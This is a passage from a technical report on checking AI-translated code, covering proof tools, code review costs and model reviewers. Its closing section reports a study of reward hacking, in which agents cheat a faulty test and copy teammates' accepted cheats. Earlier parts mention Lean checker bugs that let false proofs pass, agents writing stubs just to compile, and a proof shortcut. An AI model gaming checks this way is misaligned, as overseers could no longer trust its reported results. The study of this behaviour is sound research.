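R2C2 was far more successful than VERT had been on nearly the same set of programs, although newer models wrote the translations this time. It proved 486 of the 519 translations correct, reported counterexamples for 26 and failed on seven. Kim and colleagues also ran VERT on the new translations, and it wrongly reported differences in 120 that R2C2 had proved correct. In 32 of these, VERT had required equality instead of refinement, so it rejected, for example, a panic where the C had undefined behaviour.

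Only three of R2C2's own 26 counterexamples revealed real errors in the translation. In one, the C code stores a string's length as a 32-bit number, so for a string of 4,294,967,299 characters it stores a length of 3 and copies three characters. The Rust also truncates the length to 3 but then iterates over the whole string and panics. No ordinary test would use a four-gigabyte string. In the other two, the C returns a null pointer when memory runs out and the Rust panics, a difference many teams would accept.

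The other 23 came from working on LLVM IR instead of C. In most of these, the C code overflows a signed integer, and Clang had already turned the addition into one that wraps around. R2C2 then required the Rust to match that wrapped result, which the C language leaves undefined. Someone has to read the C to recognise these false alarms.

The average validation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91, and half took under about 13 minutes. The slowest, a function with three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. On seven hard programs, the model with the lowest price per token cost an average of $41 per program, compared with $27 for a more capable model.

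The programs in the main test averaged 13 lines, and the longest had 154. For a larger test, Kim and colleagues used the 312-line reference code for QOI, an image format. R2C2 took 12.6 hours to prove the reading function and 7 hours to prove the writing function. The QOI code is 23 times as long as the average program in the main test, and the proof took 50 times as much time.

### Rewriting zlib in Lean

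A team can also choose a new language in which programmers write proofs alongside the code, such as Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert the C compression library zlib to Lean. De Moura created Lean, so he has an interest in its success.

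Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it until they passed, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem, in ordinary notation, is

decompress(compress(*d*, *level*)) = *d*

for all data *d* under one gibibyte and every compression level. The size limit was a shortcut that Claude took to finish the proof. A June presentation from Lean (2026), the project behind the language, gives a later version in which the caller chooses the limit.

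This theorem doesn't show that the Lean program behaves like zlib. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only data that the Lean program itself compressed, while a real decompressor has to read files from many other programs, including damaged files. Claude proved further properties of the format, but the evidence that the new library matches the C one is still the test suite. When de Moura published his account in February, work was continuing on a faster Lean version, with a refinement proof that it matches the readable Lean version rather than the C library.

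The proved code held up well in testing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a test in which a Claude agent fuzzed the program for about 19 hours, with the proofs and documentation removed. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it did find that a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the archive unpacker, about which nobody had proved anything.

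A different ZIP file, also of 156 bytes, exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. When *n* was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then tried to read an enormous amount of data into them.

Lean may also be too slow to replace C. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decompressor for another format, Zstandard, that ran ten times slower than the standard tool. That is a serious drawback for software that was written in C for speed. A Lean version could still serve as the oracle for a faster Rust one.

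### What a proof can leave out

Each proof establishes one exact statement, which may not be the one the team needed. R2C2 lets a user restrict the permitted inputs, for example to positive numbers. If the real program sometimes receives a negative number, the proof doesn't cover that input. The statement can also be wrong if the arguments are matched incorrectly. Suppose a translator swaps the numerator and denominator in the fraction function from the first section. If the first agent also swaps them when it matches the arguments, Rocq could accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A person should therefore check the matching and the input restrictions, which are much shorter than the proof.

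Specifications written by experts can be wrong too. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal description of Deflate, the format zlib uses, by hand in Coq. Nobody could prove that this description matched the published standard, because the standard is written in English, so Senjak tested it on real files. De Moura mentions a system for coordinating computers that had already been formally verified. That verification contained an inconsistency that two separate tools had missed.

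In a refinement proof, the old program is the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. But the new program then has to reproduce any logic error that has a defined result. If the old C program wrongly charges customers for delivery on orders of exactly 50, a translation that corrects the mistake fails the proof.

The prover also works with a simplified model of the world outside the program:

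- **Libraries and files:** R2C2 models 25 C library functions and 49 Rust ones, and people have to trust its descriptions of the Rust ones. Its model of files leaves out buffering. If the C reads a file in several small pieces and the Rust reads it all at once, the proof fails even though the contents are the same.
- **Memory:** R2C2 doesn't yet support structures that refer to others of the same type, such as linked lists and trees, which are common in C. Its treatment of uninitialised values also relies on the translation being safe Rust.
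- **Concurrency:** R2C2's definition of a correct translation describes one call to one public function, so it doesn't cover two threads calling the function at once. Heimdall counts the instructions that protect shared data from simultaneous changes and compares the totals. A translation with the right number in the wrong places would pass.
- **Time and memory use:** a translation can be ten times slower, or leak memory, and still refine the original. De Moura gives the example of a rewritten encryption library whose running time depends on the secret key, which can allow an attacker to work out the key.

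Finally, the proof checker can be wrong. In August, Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) showed how a malicious program could make Lean accept a proof that 0 = 1. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used another Lean bug to get a tiny false proof of the theorem past the checker. Lean's developers have since released a fix for the second bug. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but an agent rewarded for finished proofs might find one by chance and keep using it. Lean has several independently written checkers, so a team can run an important proof through more than one.

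### Long proofs in mathematics and in software

Until recently, the main reason to avoid proofs was how much work they took. ImperialViolet cites seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C.

Models have made the proofs themselves much easier to produce. For the Zstandard decompressor, several models could each prove in about 20 minutes that its decoding tables were always well formed. This included proving that every entry leads only to another valid entry, so the decoder can't jump outside the table. The models had to rewrite some of the code to make the proof easier.

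Models can now also write very long mathematical proofs. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI stated its September results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, entirely in Lean. Lean began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct.

The results for translated software are much smaller.

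| Work | Code | What the proof or check established |
|---|---|---|
| VERT | 520 C programs, mostly contest solutions | No difference within a limited number of loop passes for 193, and without the limit for 15 |
| Heimdall | 115 kernel programs, mostly a few dozen to a few hundred lines | Equivalence for 109, if helper calls succeed and uninitialised memory is zero |
| R2C2 | 519 C programs averaging 13 lines, plus a 312-line image library | Refinement for 486 and for the library's two public functions |
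| zlib in Lean | One compression library | Decompression reverses the program's own compression |

Kim and colleagues also cite work in which a model proved that compiled versions of real libraries are memory-safe, though a memory-safe program can still give wrong answers. By contrast, Sim and colleagues checked their 198,000 lines only with tests, including 1,000 fuzzer-generated inputs for each of eight libraries.

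At R2C2's average of about 22 cents a line, proving all of Sim and colleagues' code would cost roughly $43,000. That estimate is probably too low, since the QOI result suggests that longer programs take more time per line, but a large company could afford even several times that amount. The bigger obstacle is that R2C2 can't yet express many of the things those programs do.

A mathematical theorem is usually a short statement about objects that mathematicians have already defined, and it doesn't change while someone is proving it. A statement about a large program has to include the program, every library it calls and whatever the operating system may do in response. If a developer changes a function, someone has to recheck its proof and perhaps write a new one. Models make it easier to replace a proof, but someone still has to decide whether the new statement is the right one.

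De Moura argues that the proof tools, not the ability of the models, now hold back verified software. The R2C2 results partly support this. All seven of R2C2's failures involved features that the tool didn't support, and when Kim and colleagues tried four models on 21 of the programs, three of the models each proved all 21. But nobody has yet shown that models can choose good invariants and specifications for a program of 100,000 lines, where a poor choice in one part can make many other parts harder to prove.

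For now, a team should save proofs for small functions that do a lot of calculation and little else, such as checksums, number parsing and the core of a decompressor. In the company's 50,000-line image library, these might total a few hundred lines that read untrusted files. At R2C2's speed on QOI, an agent would take about 19 hours to prove 300 lines, and the team would still need tests for the rest of the library.

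## What human reviewers can cover

Proofs cover only a few hundred lines so far, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose or a fuzzer generated. Code review, in which a programmer reads a change before the team merges it, can catch some of what proofs and tests miss. For example, a reviewer may notice that a function never closes a file, even if no test runs long enough for the open files to cause a failure. But people read code far more slowly than agents write it.

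### The cost of reading a million lines

Planning figures for code review usually fall between 200 and 400 lines an hour. The lower figure has good support. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed 617 programs whose developers had checked their own code, and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate.

The upper figure is less certain. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2005 and 2006. It recommends a limit of 200 to 400 lines for a single review and 300 to 500 lines per hour. The article comes from Smart Bear, the company that sold Cisco its review software.

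Both studies are much older than AI-written code, and neither looked at translations. Someone reviewing a port has two versions to read, which takes longer, but doesn't have to judge whether the design makes sense. The old rates are therefore only a rough guide. For the 1,009,272 lines added in Bun's rewrite, they give:

1,009,272 ÷ 400 ≈ 2,500 hours

1,009,272 ÷ 200 ≈ 5,000 hours

If a reviewer costs $140 an hour (the $280,000 a year used earlier, spread over 2,000 hours), one reading of the whole change would cost between $353,000 and $706,000. That is about two to four times the $165,000 that the agents cost.

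If a reviewer can read carefully for four hours a day, one person would need two and a half to five years to review Bun's rewrite. Finishing within the 11 days the rewrite took would have required roughly 60 to 115 reviewers. Regenerating code makes the problem worse, because each new version needs another reading. Krieger threw away two complete translations before he kept the third.

### How many defects reviewers find

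A reviewer who read all the code would still miss many errors. Kemerer and Paulk's developers found more than half of the defects in their code when they reviewed it at the recommended rate, so they may have missed nearly half. If the tests miss 200 translation errors and a reader finds half of them, 100 remain. A second reader might find half of those in the same amount of time, but two people tend to overlook the same difficult lines.

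Reviewers also find fewer defects per line in long changes. At Cisco, the number of defects found per thousand lines fell sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. GitHub's merges during the Copilot port averaged 6,300 lines of Rust, about 16 times the 400 lines that AgileConnection calls the absolute maximum for a review.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before merging. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any one file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. Adding 20 files would cut those odds by about 84%. However, comments are a poor measure of how well a review works, since files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Files in pull requests of about ten files were the least likely to need later fixes, perhaps because very small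 changes give reviewers too little context.

The order of the files can also affect whether reviewers find an error. In an experiment with 106 people, *First Come First Served* (2022) compared how often reviewers found two defects when the files containing them came first or last. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. At those odds, if half of reviewers found it in the first file, only about a quarter would find it in the last. The order made no difference for the other defect. GitHub lists files alphabetically by default, so every reviewer sees the same files last. A team could instead give each reviewer a different order.

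Fatigue is a plausible cause, but the usual advice to stop after an hour is less well supported than the advice about size. AgileConnection gets the one-hour limit by dividing a review size of 400 lines by a rate of 400 lines an hour, and adds that concentration generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes.

### People reviewing AI-written code

Reviewers say they are stricter with code written by AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

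*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing Python code. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a piece of code when it had the label. Many said they also read it more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in steps of the same length, which suggests that they read it in no more detail. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra time helped anyone find defects.

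Reviewers may also relax with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. The agents may have improved, though, which would make the extra approvals reasonable. The study had no direct measure of code quality and couldn't rule this out.

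*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that agents dominated the reviews that did take place. Human review may be becoming more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), over 50% of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a different but equally reasonable method of counting can reverse such trends.

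*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A review budget based on reading rates for human-written code may therefore be too low.

### Whether fluent code is harder to check

Reviewers can often spot where a person didn't understand a function because the translation is awkward, but a model can write a wrong line in the same clean style as the correct lines around it. Many practitioners made this argument in the blog posts and Reddit threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, and one wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard".

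None of these studies has measured this effect, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as a hypothesis for others to test. The nearest experiment, if anything, suggests the opposite. Rahman and colleagues' survey paper describes a trial in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes to code. They accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was complex, and clumsy code is often complex. A fairer test would give reviewers a fluent and a clumsy translation of the same program, with the same errors planted in both.

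Translation can make bugs in code that looks right even harder to spot, because a reviewer comparing two versions naturally looks for differences. Most of Bun's known regressions, such as the call inside `debug_assert!`, came from code that looks the same in both languages.

Reviewers can trace particular inputs through both versions by hand. For Bun's text conversion, a reviewer could work out what each version does with zero, two and three bytes. The three-byte case exposes the crash on a stray byte, which someone who only checked that both versions convert the text could easily miss. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55% of practitioners said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence to approve AI-written code, compared with 29% for human-written code.

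### What to read first

The porting guide is the best place for reviewers to start, because one wrong rule can cause the same mistake in hundreds of files. Anthropic recommends that people spend most of their time on the rules and the trial translation, and afterwards look for patterns in the agents' results instead of reading the code. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an interest in making full review seem unnecessary, but the advice is sound for mistakes that repeat. A rule against calls with side effects inside `debug_assert!` would have prevented Bun's hot-reloading error if the agents had followed it. A person still has to read some of the code to check that the agents follow the rules.

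Unsafe blocks should come next, since the compiler can't check them fully. In July, Bun had about 27,000 lines inside unsafe blocks. At the same reading rates, reviewing them would take 68 to 135 hours and cost $9,000 to $19,000. These estimates are too low, because whether an unsafe line is correct often depends on the code around it. Bun's code uses the `unsafe` keyword about 13,000 times. If reviewers have to read ten lines for each use, the review would take 325 to 650 hours and cost up to $91,000, which is still far less than the cost of reading everything.

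Code that parses untrusted input also deserves a full reading, because an attacker can search for a single input that the code mishandles. Fuzzers can help reviewers decide where to spend their time. Since the merge, Bun's team has run fuzzers continuously on all of Bun's parsers. When they find a bug, Claude writes a fix and a test that reproduces the problem, and a person reviews both. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 such fixes, which are small and few enough for people to review well.

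Giving reviewers a model's comments doesn't necessarily help them find serious defects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and saved no time.

### What Sumner read

Besides the porting guide and the table of lifetimes, Sumner read the workflows' output to look for problems. In his July 2026 post, he says he reviewed the code partly by checking whether the reviewing agents caught real differences between the Zig and the Rust and enforced the guide. He also read "a lot of the code" himself, with the two versions side by side.

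He doesn't say how much. If he had read for eight hours a day at 400 lines an hour, he would have covered about 35,000 lines in 11 days, or 3.5% of the change. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, he would have covered less than 9%. AgileConnection says anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

Checking the agents' reviews let him cover more code than he could by only reading the code himself. But it mainly shows whether the problems the agents report are real. To find out what they miss, a person has to read code they have approved.

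### Reading a random sample

Suppose 1% of Bun's 1,448 translated files, or about 14, each hide an error. Someone picks 100 files at random and reads them perfectly. Each file has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 100 are clean is about

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

The reader would miss all 14 errors more than a third of the time. The table also shows the chance for a reader who overlooks half the errors in the files they read. It assumes 700 lines per file, which is Bun's average number of added lines per file.

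| Files read | Chance of finding no errors, perfect reader | Chance of finding no errors, reader who overlooks half | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 86% | 53–105 |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 175–350 |
| 300 | 4% | 22% | 525–1,050 |

If the code contains 14 errors, finding one leaves the other 13 in place, unless they follow the same pattern and a script can search for it. If a reviewer who misses nothing reads a random 100 of the 1,448 files and finds no errors, up to about 40 files could still contain them, using the same 95% bound as for test runs. A random sample is therefore better for estimating how common errors are than for removing them.

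Choosing the files well can greatly improve the odds. Suppose ten of the 14 errors are in 200 files that parse input or contain a lot of unsafe code. A perfect reader who picks 100 of those 200 has less than a 0.1% chance of missing all ten, and a reader who overlooks half the errors in the files they read has about a 5% chance. But the team may guess wrong about where the errors are. Of Bun's four published regressions, only the stray byte clearly involved decoding data from outside. A team should therefore spend most of its reading time on the riskiest files and the remainder on a random sample of the others.

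### Who answers for code nobody has read

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29% of practitioners gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that nobody owns the logic when no human has deeply reviewed it.

Nobody has read all of Chromium, but most of its lines had a human author who could explain them. When an AI model ports code faithfully, the people who wrote the old code can still explain what each function is for, but they may not know why the new version handles an error differently.

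Whoever approves the merge has to take responsibility for the code that nobody read, and that is often the person who ran the agents. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who started the agent. Sumner both ran Bun's agents and decided to merge their work. A second approver who hadn't spent 11 days on the project might have found it easier to reject the merge.

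Approvers should also state what they are vouching for. For the company's 50,000-line image library, the approval might name the engineers who read the parser and every unsafe block, list the tests and fuzzing runs, and identify the files nobody has read. Rahman and colleagues similarly recommend that review tools separate a model's claims from evidence a person has checked, and show which doubts remain.

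A team can leave more code unread if it can repair the damage from bugs afterwards. Bun's team could release a test version, wait for complaints and fix the 19 regressions. A bank that sends payments to the wrong accounts may not get the money back, so it should have people read all the code that moves money, even if that costs several times as much as the translation.

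## Using other models as reviewers

A model can read a million lines in a few days, so a team can get a second opinion on every line even if people read only a few per cent of the code. Bun's team relied on adversarial review, in which a model looks only for reasons why a change is wrong.

### One author, two reviewers and a fixer

The agents that wrote, reviewed and corrected Bun's code each had their own context (the instructions, opened files and earlier reasoning that a model works from).

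Sumner says in his July 2026 post that he kept the contexts separate because Claude, like people, can be biased by wanting to merge the code it wrote. A likely cause is that the context in which Claude wrote the code is full of its arguments for each decision, so it tends to repeat them when asked whether the code is right.

Sumner says the reviewers received only the diff, which lists the lines a change adds or removes, and an instruction to assume that the code was wrong. Without the author's explanation, a reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself. But a diff can leave out the evidence of a mistake. For example, the line that set Bun's block size to 64 doesn't show that the Zig version used 2,048. Reviewers of a translation also need the old code, which Bun's reviewers had in the trial run.

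Comments are part of the diff, so some of the author's reasoning reaches the reviewer anyway. Yang and colleagues, who tested review agents at Microsoft, describe a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites. A comment and the description of the change both stated what a condition was meant to do, but the condition did something else, and every model approved it. A team could strip the comments before showing the code to one of its two reviewers, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

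The second reviewer is meant to catch errors the first one misses. If the two disagree, Anthropic recommends having a third agent decide. Its reviewers also name the porting guide rule that each error breaks, which makes recurring mistakes easy to notice. Sumner doesn't explain why he used a separate fixer, but a reviewer that had to fix everything it found might report only the errors it could fix.

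### A pipe freed too early

One of the bugs that Bun's reviewers caught involved a pipe, a channel through which one program reads another's output. Bun's code handed the pipe to libuv, a C library for input and output, and asked libuv to close it. In shortened form:

```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    // pipe is a Box<uv::Pipe>
    pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
}
```

The code compiles, but it goes wrong in four steps:

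1. `pipe` is a `Box`, so this block of code owns the pipe's memory.
2. `close` returns at once. libuv keeps the pipe's address and finishes closing it later, on the next pass through its main loop.
3. The block ends. `pipe` goes out of scope, and Rust automatically frees the memory.
4. libuv comes back to the address, which now points to freed memory. It then calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the same memory again.

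The reviewer described all this and proposed a one-line correction:

```rust
Box::leak(pipe).close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
```

`Box::leak` gives up ownership without freeing anything, so the memory lasts until `on_pipe_close` frees it. Despite the function's name, nothing leaks here.

The compiler couldn't catch the error because the borrow checker doesn't follow an address once a C library holds it. Someone comparing the Rust with the Zig line by line could easily miss it too, because Rust, unlike Zig, frees the memory automatically at the closing bracket, with no line of code to compare. A test might also have passed, since freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while.

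Finding the bug required knowing that libuv closes pipes later, which the diff doesn't mention. That information was presumably in the reviewer's training data, because many programs use libuv. A reviewer with only the diff couldn't have had the same information about a company's private library.

### Catches without a miss rate

In a post showing three bugs that the reviewers caught, Sumner says there were many more but doesn't give a total, so nobody outside the team can work out what share the reviewers missed. Assuming they let through only the 19 known regressions, they found 98% of the errors if they caught 1,000 that would otherwise have reached users, and 72% if they caught 50.

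The reviewers certainly missed more than 19 errors, since 972 test files failed on the first full run. The 972 failures don't give a miss rate either, because one error can make hundreds of files fail.

### How many bugs model reviewers find

Researchers test a reviewer by giving it a change with a known problem and checking whether any of its comments identify the problem. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) used 100 pull requests in which people had raised issues. Eight models found about 26% of these issues on average, and none found more than 31%. But people's comments are a doubtful standard because many are matters of taste.

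*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) identified the pull requests that had introduced 174 bugs, all of which developers later fixed. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8%, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges a reviewer by how sensible its comments look could therefore badly overestimate how many bugs it finds.

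Yang and colleagues got much better results with newer models that could search the whole repository. They used 1,000 open-source pull requests, half with bugs that people had caught before merging and half with bugs discovered afterwards. Counting only its five most serious findings, Claude Opus 5 identified 80% of the bugs caught before merging and 64% of those discovered later. The 64% figure is the better guide for a rewrite, because the project's own checks had missed those bugs. Across both kinds, the share found rose from 48% with Opus 4.6 in February to 72% with Opus 5 in July.

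A review by Opus 5 cost about $3, and the median change had 189 lines. At that rate, reviewing the million lines in Bun's rewrite once would cost roughly $16,000, compared with at least $353,000 if a person did it.

But Bun's rewrite would have been harder to review than these pull requests. The models did worse on long changes. Yang and colleagues' estimates imply that a model that finds 72% of bugs in changes of average length would find about 60% in changes one standard deviation longer. Bun's translated files averaged 700 lines. The models also did worse when a bug wasn't visible in the diff, and their performance fell by up to 25.5% on Microsoft's private code, where such bugs were more common.

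The agents opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs and commented on that file in 80%, but identified the bug in only 56%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only 8% of their steps.

Models find a smaller share of bugs when they have to search an entire program. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months, then had agents look for bugs in the versions from before the fixes. The best agent found 21% of the collected bugs. The agents reported many errors in arithmetic and comparisons but relatively few missing branches, which are cases the program should handle but doesn't. Missing branches made up 18% of the maintainers' fixes and 8% of the agents' findings. A model can easily drop a branch when it translates code, but a reviewer with the old code can at least compare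 the two versions.

None of these studies tested reviewers on translations. Having the old program should make many errors easier to find, but it may not help with code like `debug_assert!` that looks the same in both languages.

### False alarms

A detection rate means little on its own, because a reviewer that flagged every line would find every bug. In Paina and colleagues' study, a panel of models and a human grader judged about 85% of findings to be real bugs, including many that the maintainers had never fixed. The share was 89% to 95% for most of the reviewing models but only 64% to 73% for three.

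Telling a reviewer to search more thoroughly tends to add false alarms. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of their study, found that reviewers told to find every hidden issue produced more spurious comments. Adversarial review depends on such instructions. The extra comments can still be useful. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive review, its findings rose from about three per change to about five, and the share it found of bugs that had survived merging rose from 47% to 53%.

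False alarms matter more when no person reads them. Suppose two reviewers each make five complaints about each of Bun's 1,448 translated files, and 15% of the complaints are wrong. The agent that applies corrections then receives about 14,500 complaints, and following the roughly 2,200 wrong ones would mean changing correct code. A human author would dispute some of those, but the agent may simply apply them.

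### When reviewers miss the same bugs

If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). But two copies of the same model may tend to miss the same bugs, in which case they would miss more than 9% together.

Say 20% of bugs are invisible to every copy. A single copy misses those and another 10% by chance, which is one in eight of the visible bugs. Two copies both miss a visible bug one time in 64, so together they miss

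0.20 + 0.80 × (1/8)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.21.

| Number of reviewers | Bugs missed if reviewers are independent | Bugs missed if 20% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Adding more copies of the same model never brings the last column below 20%. A different model helps to the extent that it can detect bugs the first one can't. If it has the same overall miss rate but can detect half of the bugs that the first model can't, the two together miss about 14%.

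The best-known evidence against assuming independence comes from programmers. Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' answers. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million random inputs.

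Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they don't talk to each other.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs in a million, compared with 115 expected by chance. There were 158 pairs of programs written by different agents in which both programs sometimes failed. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

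The agents often made the same geometrical mistake. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be much too big.

Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. It worked well against mistakes that only one program made. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times.

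These experiments tested models on writing programs rather than reviewing them, but language models also share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

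The Colombian study also shows why a team shouldn't let reviewers vote. A majority vote of 15 models got 84% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 91%, although on 98% of the questions at least one model was right. If only one reviewer in 15 reports a bug, a majority vote would discard the report. It's better to check every complaint, which is possible in a rewrite because the team can settle many of them by checking against the old program.

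The closest evidence for code review comes from Paina and colleagues, who ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the same programs. Other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of the bugs that all nine had missed. Five runs of another model, Muse Spark 1.3, together found 27% of the bugs, compared with 16% for an average run. Five independent reviewers that each found 16% would together have found 58%.

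### Using a different model from the author

A model that hasn't learned that `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds may misuse it when writing code and overlook the same mistake when reviewing. A different model might catch it. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, and it tended to overrate models from its own company more than others.

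None of the code-review studies above compares reviewers on code that they wrote with code that another model wrote, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Yang and colleagues did compare groups of reviewers, in which another agent combined their findings into a single list. For bugs that had survived merging, the results were:

| Reviewers | Bugs found | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| One run of GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | $2.03 |
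| Three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | $7.48 |
| Five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | $11.47 |
| Three different models | 53% | $6.91 |

The different models did no better than three copies of one model. Only the first five findings on the combined list counted, so some of their correct findings may have been too far down. Even so, a single run of Claude Opus 5 found 64% for $3.38, so a team should use the strongest reviewer it can get before paying for more. If it then adds a second, one from another company costs little extra and may catch a few more errors.

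A human reviewer adds more variety to a review than another model does. In Yang and colleagues' data, people were better than models at spotting hard-to-maintain code but worse at spotting severe bugs.

### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Reviewers also have to reject shortcuts, such as the stubs that Bun's agents wrote to get their code to compile. If one gets through, other agents may copy it. Cheating to pass an automated check is called reward hacking, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied its spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

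Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions were to report any task the agent couldn't complete and not to write special code for the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making that test pass.

In many of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. The table combines several experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little.

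| What the agent could read | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The last row comes from the experiment closest to code review. The reviewer, also GPT-5.6 Luna, approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it and learn a way to pass from it. Of the 172 agents that then read a cheat, 59 went on to cheat themselves.

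This could happen in a rewrite, because agents read each other's code and may imitate it. But the experiments are a poor guide to how often it would. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass the faulty test, whereas an agent translating a function can usually pass by translating it properly. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheats were easy to recognise in a short program, so a 99% rejection rate doesn't mean that a reviewer would do as well with a plausible stub in a large codebase. And no experiment tested whether reviewers become more lenient after reading shortcuts that others have approved.

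The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could read an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

Two of the results suggest precautions that cost little:

- **Warn early.** When a teammate's cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.
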